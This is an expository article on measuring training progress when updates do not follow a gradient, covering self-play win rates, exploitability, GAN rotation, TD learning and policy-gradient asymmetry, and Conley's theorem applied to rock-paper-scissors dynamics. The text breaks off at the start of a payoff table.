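# Measuring progress when training does not follow a gradient: self-play, adversarial training and evolution

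## What is a progress measure, and why does ordinary training have one?

A progress measure is a number, computed from a training run, that should move in one direction as the system improves. Most machine learning has one from the start because training works by lowering a loss, a function that scores how badly the model does on a set of examples. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to reduce this loss, so the loss is also a record of how far training has come.

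Some kinds of training lack such a function. A program may learn a game by playing against itself, a model may train on inputs that a second model picks to defeat it, and a population may evolve in competition with another. In each case the learner adapts to opponents that are also changing, and its changes often do not follow the slope of any one function. Evolutionary biologists, game theorists and machine-learning researchers have all looked for a number that could replace the loss in such systems.

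### Why the loss falls

Write w for the parameters and L(w) for the loss. The gradient ∇L(w) is the vector that points in the direction in which L rises fastest, and its length ‖∇L(w)‖ is the steepness of the slope there. Gradient descent moves the parameters the opposite way. In the idealised version with infinitely small steps, known as gradient flow, the parameters obey

dw/dt = −∇L(w).

The chain rule then gives the rate at which the loss changes:

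dL/dt = ∇L(w) · dw/dt = −‖∇L(w)‖².

The squared length of the gradient is never negative, so the loss never rises, and it stays constant only where the gradient is zero. *Games, Dynamics & Optimization* (Mertikopoulos, 2020) calls L a strict Lyapunov function of the flow, meaning a function of the current state that never rises along the system's path and strictly falls except at states where the system settles. The argument holds for a parabola or a network with a billion parameters, provided that the engineer plots the same function whose gradient drives the update.

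Real training takes finite steps, and a long step can overshoot the bottom of a valley and land higher up on the far side. Cho's lecture note *Machine Learning* (2025) works out how long a step can safely be. Suppose that the gradients at any two points differ by at most K times the distance between the points. A step of size η then guarantees

L(after) ≤ L(before) − (η − Kη²/2) ‖∇L‖²,

which is a real drop as long as η is below 2/K, and the largest guaranteed drop comes at η = 1/K. Noise weakens the guarantee further. Computing the gradient over millions of examples at every step costs too much, so engineers use a small random batch, whose gradient is right on average and wrong in any single step. The expected gain from a step is proportional to η and the damage from noise to η², so small steps still lower the loss on average. Near a minimum the gain vanishes and the noise does not. With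 a constant step size, as *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) explains, the parameters reach the neighbourhood of a resting point and then fluctuate there.

The guarantee fails for neural networks even without noise. In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) trained networks on the whole dataset at every step and tracked the sharpness, which is the curvature of the loss in its most curved direction. The sharpness rose to about 2/η, where η is the step size, and hovered there. Steps begin to overshoot at this value, and the loss went up and down over short spans but fell over long ones. In *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024) averaged out the oscillations to derive a smooth path, and proved that the loss along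 this path never rises. The raw loss is higher by an amount that depends on the size of the oscillations. Their derivation of the path is informal and covers only noiseless training, and the path tracks real runs less well at large step sizes. Marion (2026), in *Edge Flow*, proposes another smooth model of the same regime, because the classical inequality does not apply there. In practice, the loss falls only as a trend, so engineers smooth the curve before they read it.

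### When the opponent learns too

In self-play, a learner trains against itself, an earlier version of itself, or another learner that trains alongside it. For example, a Go program plays many games against a copy of itself, and after each batch an algorithm makes the winning side's moves more likely. Adversarial training means training a model on inputs that a search or a second model has chosen to make it fail. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), a generator network produces fake images and a discriminator network learns to tell them from real ones, and each improves at the other's expense.

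The learner's own score is close to useless as a measure of progress, although it is the natural thing to plot. Suppose that a player's chance of winning depends only on the difference between its skill and its opponent's. If training raises both skills by the same amount, the win rate does not change. Two equally skilled players, for example, would each still win half their games. The win rate would also stay flat if neither had learned anything, or if both had got worse by the same amount.

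In *PyTAG* (2024), a study of agents that learn tabletop games, the self-play win rate stayed near 50% throughout training in most games, including the card game Exploding Kittens. In tic-tac-toe it fell to nearly zero as the agents improved, because competent players draw. Someone who saw only that curve would think training had collapsed. The losses in a GAN do change, but *A Domain Agnostic Measure for Monitoring and Evaluating GANs* (Grnarova, Levy and colleagues, 2018) describes them as largely uninformative, since each network can undo the other's progress.

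Players can also keep succeeding against their current opponents without making any overall progress. In *Unpicking Tartan CIAO Plots*, Cartlidge and Bullock (2004) evolved two populations of 20 rock-paper-scissors players for 256 generations. Each player had its own probabilities of choosing rock, paper or scissors, and the players that scored best against the other population were the most likely to reproduce. When one population leaned towards paper, selection pushed the other towards scissors, which in turn favoured rock in the first. The populations returned to their earlier strategies roughly every 40 generations. Cartlidge and Bullock conclude that plots of scores against current opponents are "effectively meaningless" as a record of progress, because an observer cannot tell from them whether the system is improving, cycling or drifting at random.

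### Exploitability

Game theory provides a measure of progress that does not change with the opponent. In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss. Let u(p, q) be the first player's expected payoff when the first player uses strategy p and the second uses q. The second player then receives −u(p, q). A strategy may be random, such as playing rock or paper with equal probability. A best response is the strategy that scores highest against a given opponent. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy.

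Exploitability, in a two-player zero-sum game, is the sum of what each player could gain by switching to a best response. The first player could gain max u(p′, q) − u(p, q), where p′ ranges over all the first player's strategies. The second could gain u(p, q) − min u(p, q′), where q′ ranges over all the second player's. In the sum the current payoff cancels:

exploitability(p, q) = max u(p′, q) − min u(p, q′).

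The score that a self-play curve shows has dropped out. The remaining quantity is never negative, and *Last-Iterate Convergence with Full and Noisy Feedback in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2022) states that it is zero if and only if the pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium.

Suppose a win in rock-paper-scissors is worth 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0. If the first player always plays rock and the second plays each move a third of the time, both average 0.

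- The first player can gain nothing by switching, because every move averages 0 against a uniform opponent.
- The second player can switch to paper, win every round and average 1, a gain of 1.

Exploitability is therefore 0 + 1 = 1. It would be 0 if both players played uniformly and 2 if both always played rock, yet the score is level in all three cases.

In this example, the second player gains because the first player's strategy is weak. Scoring each strategy separately assigns the weakness to the right player. A strategy's score is the value of the game (the payoff under equilibrium play) minus the strategy's payoff against a best response. *Analysis of Hannan Consistent Selection for Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2018) uses this definition, which gives 1 for constant rock and 0 for uniform play.

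Published figures for the same pair of strategies can differ by a factor of two, because some papers report the sum of the two gains and others report the average. *OpenSpiel* (2019), which describes a software framework for learning in games, calls the sum NashConv and uses "exploitability" for half of it. *Domain-Independent Game Abstraction using Word Embedding Techniques* (2026) also takes the average, which is 0.5 in the example. GAN researchers call the sum the duality gap.

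### Three demands on a progress measure

A useful progress measure has to meet three requirements. It has to trend in one direction as training proceeds. Better systems have to score better on it. And engineers have to be able to compute it during training without using too much of the run's compute.

A number can meet one demand on a progress measure and fail another. A count of completed updates always rises and takes no extra computation, but it does not measure quality. The training loss is a much better measure. It tends to fall as training proceeds, and it takes almost no extra computation because each update already involves computing it. However, Cho's lecture note distinguishes the function that training lowers from the one that defines a good model, which is the loss on new data. A model can keep improving on examples it has seen while getting worse on new ones. Engineers therefore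 measure the loss on examples kept out of training. This works because those examples do not change in response to the model.

Unlike the training loss, exploitability has a definite meaning, which is how much a perfect opponent could win. A player with low exploitability loses little even to a worst-case opponent, but it may still be bad at punishing mistakes. *Approximate exploitability* (2020) reports a match in which a near-equilibrium strategy, computed with an algorithm called CFR+, won only 30% of the available reward against an exploitable agent.

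Ordinary self-play doesn't force exploitability down either. *Student of Games* (2021) presents an algorithm that combines learning with search. The algorithm's exploitability fell during training in two small games, a simplified poker and a reduced version of the board game Scotland Yard, but the paper warns that standard reinforcement learning (training by reward) in self-play has no such guarantee in this setting. Grnarova and colleagues also saw spikes in the duality gap of their GANs, though in stable runs on simple artificial data the gap went to zero once the generator had matched the data.

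The harder obstacle is computing the duality gap, which requires a maximum over every strategy an opponent could use. Finding that maximum is trivial with three moves but infeasible in chess or Go, so researchers train another learner, called an exploiter, to search for a best response. The resulting estimate depends on how well the exploiter does. *On Duality Gap as a Measure for Monitoring GAN Training* (Sidheekh, Aimen and colleagues, 2020) attributes the duality gap's practical limits to this estimation step. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends using the same exploiter with the same settings when comparing several systems.

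### Measures of a state and measures of a history

Loss and exploitability depend only on the current state, so anyone who has the current parameters can compute them without knowing the run's history. Only a quantity of this kind can be a Lyapunov function. The score against a fixed opponent also depends only on the current state. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) tests successive checkpoints (saved copies from a training run) against a precomputed Nash equilibrium strategy in Leduc Hold'em, a very small form of poker, and the agents' shortfall against it shrank steadily. Fixing the opponent makes scores comparable across checkpoints, but the scores can miss some weaknesses. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always chooses rock breaks even against the equilibrium strategy, just as a perfect player does. The poker result is informative only because some bad play in poker does lose money to an equilibrium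 opponent.

Other measures compare checkpoints with each other. The simplest is a match between the current version and an older one. Elo ratings also use such comparisons, combining many results into one number per player. Miconi and Channon, in *Analysing co-evolution among artificial 3D creatures*, arranged the results of matches between champions of different generations in a grid. A full grid with N champions on each side takes N² contests, so they sampled roughly every tenth of 500 generations, which cut the number of contests a hundredfold. A win over an ancestor compares only those two players, so Simione and Nolfi (2019) distinguish progress against current, ancient and new competitors, and note that prolonged success against competitors does not imply general progress.

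A measure can also sum over the whole run. The standard example is regret, which is the learner's total loss minus the total loss of the best single choice in hindsight. Theorists want regret to grow more slowly than the number of steps, so that the average regret per step goes to zero. Because this condition applies only to the average over the run, the learner's final strategy can still be easy to beat.

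## Which training updates are not the gradient of any function?

In ordinary training, each update follows the gradient of a loss. We can check whether another training method has such a function by applying calculus to its update, without searching through possible objectives.

Let F(w) be the update field, which gives the direction and speed at which training would move the parameters from w. In gradient descent, F = −∇L, where L is the loss. The Jacobian of F is the matrix of its partial derivatives. Its entry in row i and column j, ∂Fᵢ/∂wⱼ, measures how a small change in parameter j alters the update to parameter i. If F is smooth and is the gradient of some function φ, that entry is the second derivative of φ with respect to wᵢ and wⱼ. The order of differentiation doesn't matter, so the Jacobian must be symmetric. If ∂Fᵢ/∂wⱼ and ∂Fⱼ/∂wᵢ differ at even one point, F is therefore not the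 gradient of any function. Conversely, if the parameters can take any real values, a smooth field whose Jacobian is symmetric everywhere is the gradient of some function.

Geometrically, F is a gradient exactly when its line integral around every closed loop in parameter space is zero. The line integral adds up the component of F that points along the path. If F is the gradient of φ, this sum is the total change in φ, which is zero when the path returns to its start. A system with a single parameter always passes this test, because a loop can only return by retracing its path, so the contributions cancel.

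### The game xy

Take f(x, y) = xy, where one player controls x and tries to make f small while the other controls y and tries to make it large. If both follow their own gradients with infinitely small steps, then

dx/dt = −y and dy/dt = x.

The update (−y, x) is not the gradient of any function, because its Jacobian, with rows (0, −1) and (1, 0), is not symmetric. It also fails the loop test. On the circle of radius 1, the update has length 1 and always points along the circle, so it sums to 2π over one lap. A function with this gradient would have to increase by 2π on every lap and still return to its starting value, which is impossible.

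The players do travel along such circles. Their squared distance from the equilibrium at (0, 0) changes at the rate 2x(−y) + 2y(x) = 0, so they never get closer or further away. Exploitability has no downward trend either. If both players must choose numbers between −1 and 1, it equals |x| + |y|, which on a circle of radius 0.5 rises and falls between 0.5 and about 0.71 four times per lap.

Finite steps make matters worse. If both players move at once with step size η, the new position is (x − ηy, y + ηx), and its squared distance from the equilibrium is

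(x − ηy)² + (y + ηx)² = (1 + η²)(x² + y²).

Every step multiplies the squared distance by 1 + η², so 100 steps with η = 0.1 multiply it by about 2.7. Smaller steps slow the drift but don't stop it. Taking 1,000 steps of size 0.01 covers the same amount of time and still increases the squared distance by about 10%. *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* (2018) likewise proves that, for a GAN with one parameter per network, the sum of the two squared parameters stays constant in continuous time but grows under simultaneous steps at every learning rate.

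Conflict between the players is not enough to cause the rotation. *Convergence of gradient descent-ascent analyzed as a Newtonian dynamical system with dissipation* (Seung, 2019) compares xy with (x² − y²)/2, the same surface turned by 45 degrees. The second game is also zero-sum, but its players go straight to the origin. The games differ in the mixed derivative ∂²f/∂x∂y, which measures how much one player's gradient depends on the other player's choice. In any zero-sum game, this derivative enters the Jacobian once with a minus sign and once with a plus sign, so the Jacobian is symmetric only if the derivative is zero. Simultaneous updates in a zero-sum game therefore follow a gradient only when neither player's update depends on what the other does.

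### Potential games and rotating games

Most games lie between these two examples. *The Mechanics of n-Player Differentiable Games* (Balduzzi, Racanière and colleagues, 2018) separates the two tendencies by writing the Jacobian J as the sum of a symmetric matrix S = (J + Jᵀ)/2 and an antisymmetric matrix A = (J − Jᵀ)/2, where Jᵀ is J with rows and columns swapped. If A is zero everywhere, the game is a potential game, and the players' combined update is gradient descent on one function even though each player has its own loss. If S is zero everywhere, the paper calls the game Hamiltonian, after the equations of mechanics that conserve energy. The quantity conserved in the game is half the squared length of the update, which for xy is (x² + y²)/2.

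Balduzzi and colleagues use the split to correct the update. Their method, symplectic gradient adjustment, adds a term, computed from A, that bends the path inwards. *MultiLRSGA* (Foglia, 2026) takes a version that saves computation by approximating the second derivatives and extends it to any number of players.

The matrix split describes one point at a time, but for games with a finite list of strategies, *Flows and Decompositions of Games* (Candogan, Menache and colleagues, 2010) splits the whole game. It represents the game as a graph with one node for every combination of the players' strategies and an edge between any two combinations that differ in one player's choice. Each edge is labelled with the payoff that this player gains by switching. In a potential game, these gains are differences in the value of a single function, so they add up to zero around any closed loop.

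Matching pennies fails this test. Two players each show heads or tails, and one wins 1 from the other if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. From any combination, the loser can gain 2 by turning a coin over, which makes the other player the loser. After four such moves the coins are back where they started, and the gains add up to 8. Candogan and colleagues call games that consist only of such cycles harmonic, and rock-paper-scissors is also harmonic. Every finite game is the sum of a potential part, a harmonic part and a "nonstrategic" part, which changes payoffs but not what any player gains by switching.

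Bichler, Legacci and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing the Convergence of Game Dynamics via Potentialness*, turn the decomposition into a score. If P and H are the lists of edge gains in the potential and harmonic parts, then

potentialness = ‖P‖ / (‖P‖ + ‖H‖).

The score is 1 for a potential game such as the prisoner's dilemma and 0 for a harmonic game such as matching pennies. Bichler and colleagues generated a million games with random payoffs for each combination of number of players and number of actions. They ran a standard learning rule on these games, online mirror descent, in which players shift probability towards actions that currently have high payoffs. Learning rarely converged in games that scored below 0.4 and mostly converged in those above 0.6. The pattern also appeared in economic games. All-pay auctions, where losing bidders pay too, scored very low when bidders knew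 one another's valuations, and learning failed there. It succeeded in first-price and second-price auctions, which scored much higher.

The learning rule partly explains this result, because it can settle only at a strict equilibrium, where any player who switched actions alone would do worse. Such equilibria are more common in games with high potentialness. But among random games that had one, higher potentialness still made convergence more likely. An engineer can use potentialness before training to predict that a run may cycle, but not to track the run, since it depends only on the payoffs, which do not change. Computing it also requires a full payoff table. The projection matrix has about ten thousand entries for two players with five actions each and about ten million for four players, so the computation is far from feasible for games between neural networks.

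### GANs and self-play

Practical methods leave the gradient for a common reason. The update treats something as fixed that in fact depends on the parameters.

In a GAN, each network's gradient treats the other network's parameters as fixed. If one network's gain is the other's loss, the argument about mixed derivatives applies directly. The combined update could then be the gradient of a function only if the discriminator's gradient did not depend on the generator, and such a discriminator would be useless. If the opponent instead responds optimally before every step, the learner descends a single function, its worst-case loss.

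Balduzzi and colleagues trained a small GAN on points from a four-by-four grid of clusters. Under simultaneous gradient steps, the generator covered only some of the clusters and later hopped between them, which they compare to the cycles in xy. With their correction, it converged to the full grid. The correction changed the update but not the networks' losses, which is good evidence that rotation caused the failure in this small problem. For larger networks, *A Closer Look at the Optimization Landscapes of Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019) argues for studying the combined update field rather than each network's loss surface. It introduces a plot that shows rotation and attraction near resting points.

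Self-play can involve a single set of parameters, which makes the missing objective easier to overlook. Let u(w, v) be the payoff of a player with parameters w against one with parameters v in a symmetric zero-sum game, so that u(w, v) = −u(v, w). A player's payoff against itself, u(w, w), is then always 0 and has no slope to follow. Self-play instead differentiates u(w, v) with respect to w alone and then sets v equal to w. The Jacobian of this update has two terms:

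- The learner's own second derivatives form a symmetric matrix.
- The effect of the opponent's parameters on the learner's gradient forms an antisymmetric matrix, because swapping the players flips the sign of the payoff.

An objective exists only if the antisymmetric term is zero everywhere. This holds when the payoff is the difference in skill, u(w, v) = s(w) − s(v), in which case self-play follows the gradient of s. In rock-paper-scissors the payoff is linear in each player's probabilities, so the symmetric term is zero and only the antisymmetric term, a rotation, remains. Training against a frozen older version has an objective, u(w, v) with v held fixed, but only until the engineer replaces the opponent.

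### Temporal-difference learning

An update can fail to be the gradient of any function even when there is no opponent. Temporal-difference (TD) learning is a standard way to predict how much reward an agent will collect from each state of its environment. A reward k steps ahead is multiplied by γᵏ, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. When the agent moves from state s to state s′ and receives reward r, the simplest version, TD(0), moves the prediction V(s) towards r + γV(s′).

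Each step of temporal-difference (TD) learning reduces the squared gap between a prediction and a target by gradient descent, treating the target as fixed even though it contains a prediction that depends on the same parameters. *Target-Based Temporal Difference Learning* (2019) describes each step as a gradient step on a loss whose target changes after the step. Each of these temporary losses is a function of the parameters, but the updates as a whole do not follow the gradient of any single function.

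The asymmetry appears in a ring of three states, where the agent always moves from state 1 to 2, from 2 to 3 and from 3 back to 1, and stores one prediction per state. The average update for state 1 depends on the prediction for state 2, with a Jacobian entry of γ/3, but the update for state 2 does not depend on the prediction for state 1, so the opposite entry is 0.

If the agent instead moves in either direction with equal probability, both entries are γ/6 and the update is a gradient. *Approximate Temporal Difference Learning is a Gradient Descent for Reversible Policies* (Ollivier, 2018) proves that the TD update is a gradient whenever each transition occurs as often as its reverse in the long run. TD then descends a weighted error between the predicted and true values, even when a neural network makes the predictions. Ollivier notes that the condition is restrictive. It suits navigation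 problems in which the agent can undo any move, but fails when actions have irreversible effects.

### The policy gradient as usually implemented

Policy-gradient methods adjust an agent's policy, the probabilities with which it chooses its actions, to increase its expected reward. The true gradient of the discounted reward weights the contribution from step t by γᵗ. With γ = 0.99, this weight is below 0.01 after 500 steps, so the later part of a long episode would hardly affect the update. Common implementations omit this weight and keep γ only in the estimate of future reward.

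Nota and Thomas (2019), in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?*, show with two states what the omission does. In the first state the agent either continues, with probability p₁, or ends the episode. In the second it earns a reward of 1 with probability p₂. Each probability has its own parameter, θ₁ or θ₂. The discounted objective is γp₁p₂, and its gradient is

(γp₁′p₂, γp₁p₂′),

where the primes mark derivatives with respect to the corresponding parameter. The implemented update is

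(γp₁′p₂, p₁p₂′).

The update drops the factor γ from one component but not the other. The off-diagonal entries of its Jacobian are therefore γp₁′p₂′ and p₁′p₂′, which differ at every point whenever γ is below 1, so no function has this update as its gradient, even in a small region. The update does not correctly account for how changing θ₁ affects how often the agent reaches the second state.

With γ = 0.99 the two entries differ by only 1%, but Nota and Thomas argue that the omission can still matter. They construct an example to make the update fail, in which one parameter sets the probability p of the same action in every state. They set γ to 0 for simplicity and say that long tasks produce similar examples at 0.99 and above. The update drives p towards 0, where the total reward is −99, although always choosing the action would earn +99. Because there is only one parameter, the update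 must be the gradient of some function, in this case −2p. This function rises throughout training while the policy gets steadily worse, so it is useless as a progress measure.

Nota and Thomas reviewed the eight policy-gradient algorithms in a popular software library and found that all of them omit the weight. Only one of the original papers mentions it. In a version revised in October 2026, they limit their theorem to updates computed from fresh episodes and summed over each episode. PPO, a widely used algorithm, builds temporary objectives from a fixed batch of data. These objectives do have gradients, and the theorem does not cover them. Nota and Thomas also acknowledge that methods without the weight work well in practice, for reasons that are still unclear. *On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) treats the usual update as a biased estimate of the gradient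 of undiscounted reward. On that view, total reward is the natural curve to watch, but because of the bias it isn't guaranteed to rise.

### Lyapunov functions without a gradient

An update with an asymmetric Jacobian is not the gradient of any function, but it may still have a Lyapunov function, which only has to fall along the path. Balduzzi and colleagues' claim that without a single objective "there is no way to measure progress" is therefore too strong.

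Even ordinary training can use an update that is not a gradient. Suppose an engineer minimizes a loss L(x, y) by gradient descent but gives y twice the learning rate of x. The off-diagonal entries of the update's Jacobian are then −∂²L/∂x∂y and −2∂²L/∂x∂y, which are generally unequal, so the update is generally not the gradient of any function. L still falls because each parameter moves downhill.

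A spiral shows the same thing with real rotation. Balduzzi and colleagues test their method on a game in which one player controls x and lowers x²/2 + 10xy, while the other controls y and lowers y²/2 − 10xy. In continuous time,

dx/dt = −x − 10y and dy/dt = −y + 10x.

The Jacobian has rows (−1, −10) and (10, −1), so no potential function exists. The squared distance from the equilibrium at (0, 0) changes at the rate

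2x(−x − 10y) + 2y(−y + 10x) = −2(x² + y²).

The terms with the factor 10 cancel. Although the players circle rapidly, their squared distance from the equilibrium falls at every moment except at the equilibrium itself, so it is a Lyapunov function. Neither player's loss would show this progress, because both losses keep changing sign as the players circle. An engineer could instead plot the squared length of the update, which equals 101(x² + y²) in this game and can be computed without knowing where the equilibrium is.

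In any linear system, the antisymmetric part of the Jacobian rotates the state around the resting point without changing its distance from it, so only the symmetric part determines whether that distance shrinks. When one player minimizes xy and the other maximizes it, the symmetric part is zero. The state then returns to its starting point, an exact case of recurrence, so no function can strictly decrease along the whole path.

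Like the spiral, temporal difference (TD) learning generally does not follow the gradient of any function. Liu and Olshevsky (2020), in *Temporal Difference Learning as Gradient Splitting*, study TD with predictions that are linear in the parameters. They show that the average update has the same inner product with the direction to its resting point as the negative gradient of a certain convex function, although the two vectors may differ. Sufficiently small average steps therefore reduce the squared distance to the resting point. *Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning* (2024) gives a similar condition for neural networks, that the symmetric part of the Jacobian J be negative definite (vᵀJv < 0 for every nonzero vector v). Networks do not automatically meet this condition, and TD with nonlinear predictions can diverge.

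Rotation still has a cost once steps are finite. In the spiral game, a simultaneous step of size η multiplies the squared distance by

(1 − η)² + (10η)² = 1 − 2η + 101η²,

which is below 1 only if η is less than 2/101, or about 0.02. Without the terms in 10xy, any step size below 2 would work. Balduzzi and colleagues tried 0.01, 0.032 and 0.1, and saw very slow convergence, slow divergence and rapid divergence. The formula gives factors of 0.990, 1.039 and 1.81 for these sizes. *The Numerics of GANs* (2017) identifies the same problem in GAN training, where strong rotation can force extremely small steps even when the equilibrium attracts nearby states.

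## When can a quantity that only rises or only falls exist?

A path that spirals into an equilibrium has a Lyapunov function even though no potential function exists, but a path that circles the equilibrium forever has no Lyapunov function. Most of the systems that engineers and biologists care about lie between these two cases. In two dimensions, a continuous path settles down, approaches a cycle, or follows a slightly more complicated combination of the two. In three or more dimensions, it can also be chaotic. In the late 1970s, the mathematician Charles Conley found a description that covers all these cases and shows where a quantity that only falls must exist.

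### Conley's theorem

Conley's theorem concerns flows, deterministic rules that move a state continuously through time. A flow returns exactly to a periodic state, and it repeatedly comes back arbitrarily close to a recurrent one. Conley used a looser notion of return, in which a state is chain recurrent if the system can get back to it with arbitrarily small nudges.

A state is chain recurrent if, for every positive ε and τ, a system started there can return to it after finitely many rounds of running for at least time τ and then being nudged by a distance of at most ε. *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022) compares the nudges to rounding errors that an adversary manipulates to convince a computer's user that the system is on a cycle. Two chain recurrent states belong to the same chain component if nudged paths of this kind lead from each to the other.

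Suppose that the possible states form a compact space, which for our purposes means a closed and bounded one. Conley proved that every flow on such a space has a continuous function V, with values between 0 and 1, that has two properties:

- V falls strictly along the path from any state that is not chain recurrent.
- V is constant on each chain component, and it can take a different value on each.

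Mathematicians call V a complete Lyapunov function. Razvan's *On Conley's Fundamental Theorem of Dynamical Systems* credits Franks with extending the result to invertible maps, which describe change in discrete steps, and Hurley with extending it to spaces that are not compact. Both extensions matter for training because algorithms take discrete steps and nothing bounds a network's parameters in advance.

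The proof builds V from attractors. An attractor is a set that draws in all nearby states, and its dual repeller consists of the states that never approach it. Each such pair has a function that equals 0 on the attractor and 1 on the repeller and falls along every path between them. *Notes on Chain Recurrence and Lyapunonv Functions* (2017) proves that a state is chain recurrent exactly when, for every pair, it lies in the attractor or the repeller. Any other state lies between the two for at least one pair, so V, a weighted sum of all these functions, falls there.

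Replicator dynamics, the standard model of selection among strategies, provide a simple example. Each strategy's share of the population grows in proportion to its payoff above the average. Suppose everyone plays either rock or paper, and a win is worth 1 and a loss −1. If p is the share of paper, then dp/dt = p(1 − p). Every mixed population moves towards paper, and tiny nudges cannot carry it back. The only chain recurrent states are therefore all rock and all paper. The share of rock is a complete Lyapunov function because it is 1 when everyone plays rock, 0 when everyone plays paper, and falls over time in every mixed population.

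### Rock-paper-scissors

Now add scissors, and let x, y and z be the shares of rock, paper and scissors. Rock earns z − y on average, paper earns x − z and scissors earns y − x. The population's average payoff is 0, because every win is somebody else's loss. The replicator equations are then

dx/dt = x(z − y), dy/dt = y(x − z), dz/dt = z(y − x).

The product of the shares changes at the rate

xyz [(z − y) + (x − z) + (y − x)] = 0.

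A population that starts at (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) therefore keeps a product of 0.03125 forever. The product at the equilibrium, where the shares are equal, is 1/27, or about 0.037. The states with a product of 0.03125 form a closed ring around the equilibrium, and the population travels round it, with each share swinging between about 0.19 and 0.5.

Relative entropy measures how far one set of shares is from another. Measured from the equilibrium, it equals

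−ln 3 − (1/3) ln(xyz),

which depends only on the product and so stays near 0.057 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Exploitability does change, but without a trend. If two players both use the population's current shares as their strategy, their exploitability moves between about 0.26 and 0.54 and back three times per lap.

A small nudge can move the population inwards or outwards to the next ring. The rings fill the space between the equilibrium and the states where some strategy is missing, so a finite number of nudges leads from any mixed population to any other. When one strategy is missing, the population moves from rock to paper, from paper to scissors, or from scissors to rock, and a nudge at each pure state introduces the next strategy. The whole space is therefore one chain component, and Conley's function is constant on it and cannot measure progress. The share of rock, which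 was a perfect progress measure with two strategies, oscillates with three.

The result also holds when two separate players each have their own shares. *The Replicator Dynamic, Chain Components and the Response Graph* (Biggar and Shames, 2022) uses the same graph of strategy combinations as Candogan and colleagues, but replaces the gain on each edge with an arrow to the combination that the switching player prefers. Biggar and Shames prove that if every combination can be reached from every other by following the arrows, all states are chain recurrent under replicator dynamics. Matching pennies meets this condition because its four arrows form a single cycle, and rock-paper-scissors is one of their examples. In potential games, the chain components where play ends up are exactly the equilibria in pure strategies, so Conley's function distinguishes the outcome from the path towards it. The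 ranking method α-Rank uses the same graph to approximate these final components.

### Why recurrence rules out an objective

Larger games often have no closed loops, so a path may never return exactly to its start. Returning arbitrarily close is still enough to rule out a progress measure.

Let s(t) be the state at time t, and let h be a continuous function that never rises along the path. If the path is recurrent, there are later and later times t₁, t₂, … at which the state gets ever closer to s(0). Because h is continuous, h(s(tₖ)) approaches h(s(0)). Now pick any time t. For every tₖ after t,

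h(s(0)) ≥ h(s(t)) ≥ h(s(tₖ)).

The right-hand side approaches the left-hand side, so h(s(t)) equals h(s(0)). Since t was arbitrary, h is constant along the path. The same argument with the inequalities reversed covers functions that never fall.

Lechon-Alonso, Dennehy and colleagues (2025), in *Disc Game Dynamics*, call a slightly stronger version of this the "No Objective" lemma. They also rule out continuous functions that fluctuate but have a trend, meaning that the lowest value still to come keeps rising or the highest value still to come keeps falling. This is a serious limitation, because in much of ordinary training the loss falls only as a trend. Smoothing the curve doesn't help either, because in a deterministic flow the average of h over the next hundred units of time is itself a continuous function of the current state, so the same proof applies to it.

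The lemma requires h to be non-constant. This has to mean non-constant along the path, because the product xyz differs from ring to ring but stays constant during a run.

The lemma assumes recurrence, which Lechon-Alonso and colleagues prove separately for replicator dynamics in symmetric two-player zero-sum games. They rewrite such a game as a sum of disc games, in which each player is a point in a plane and the payoff of (a, b) against (c, d) is ad − bc. If the payoff needs only finitely many disc games, the population behaves like a set of coupled oscillators. The flow preserves volume in suitable coordinates, and it stays within a bounded region if the game has an equilibrium in which every type is present. Under these conditions, Poincaré's recurrence theorem implies that almost every state returns close to its start.

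Without such an equilibrium, the population can move in a consistent direction. Lechon-Alonso and colleagues describe how selection first removes dominated strategies, after which the population circulates among the remaining ones. If the payoff is the difference in skill, the population concentrates on the most skilled types it contains, without circulating.

Requiring continuity excludes some functions that do rise. On a recurrent path that never repeats exactly, we could label each state with the time the system took to reach it from a chosen start. This label rises forever, like a count of training steps. But almost identical states would have very different labels, so we can't learn anything about a state's quality from its label.

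### Finite steps move outward

Multiplicative weights is the discrete-time counterpart of replicator dynamics. Each step multiplies each strategy's share by exp(ηu), where u is the strategy's payoff and η is the step size, then divides all the shares by their sum Z so they add up to 1 again.

In rock-paper-scissors the three payoffs add up to 0, so the three multipliers multiply to 1 and each step changes the product of the shares from xyz to xyz/Z³. The average payoff is also 0 and the exponential function is convex, so Z is greater than 1 and the product falls at every step, unless the three shares are equal. From (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) with η = 0.1, one step lowers the product from 0.03125 to about 0.031235 and raises the relative entropy by about 0.00016.

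Unlike the continuous rule, the discrete rule therefore has a continuous function of the state that only falls. This function, xyz, is a complete Lyapunov function. It is constant on each of the two chain components, which are the equilibrium and the set of states with a missing strategy, and it falls everywhere else. However, xyz falls as the population moves away from the equilibrium, so a quantity can fall at every step of training because the system is getting worse.

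This outward drift is common. *Chaos, Extremism and Optimism* (2020) describes earlier proofs, also based on a potential-function argument, that multiplicative weights approaches the boundary of the strategy space in zero-sum games even when an equilibrium lies in the interior. The paper's own theorem covers almost all zero-sum games but excludes rock-paper-scissors. In *Fast and Furious Learning in Zero-Sum Games*, Bailey and Piliouras (2019) point out that under a family of learning rules, the strategies move away from equilibrium in such games. These rules have a reputation for converging to equilibrium because the average of the strategies does converge.

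*Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games* (2021) shows that a random version of the rule also converges to the boundary. When the game has an interior equilibrium with rational probabilities, the expected time for play to return to any closed region of the interior after leaving it is infinite.

### Could another learning rule converge?

Replicator dynamics might be a poor choice of rule, so Milionis and colleagues considered every rule that maps the players' current strategies continuously to their next ones, however unnatural the rule or however much computation it needs. They proved that for some games, no such rule has a chain recurrent set equal to the set of Nash equilibria. In those games, under any such rule, play from some starting points cycles, settles on something other than an equilibrium, or leaves an equilibrium once there.

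Their example is a variant of rock-paper-scissors due to Kohlberg and Mertens. Each cell gives the row player's payoff and then the column player's.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1, 1 | 0, −1 | −1, 1 |
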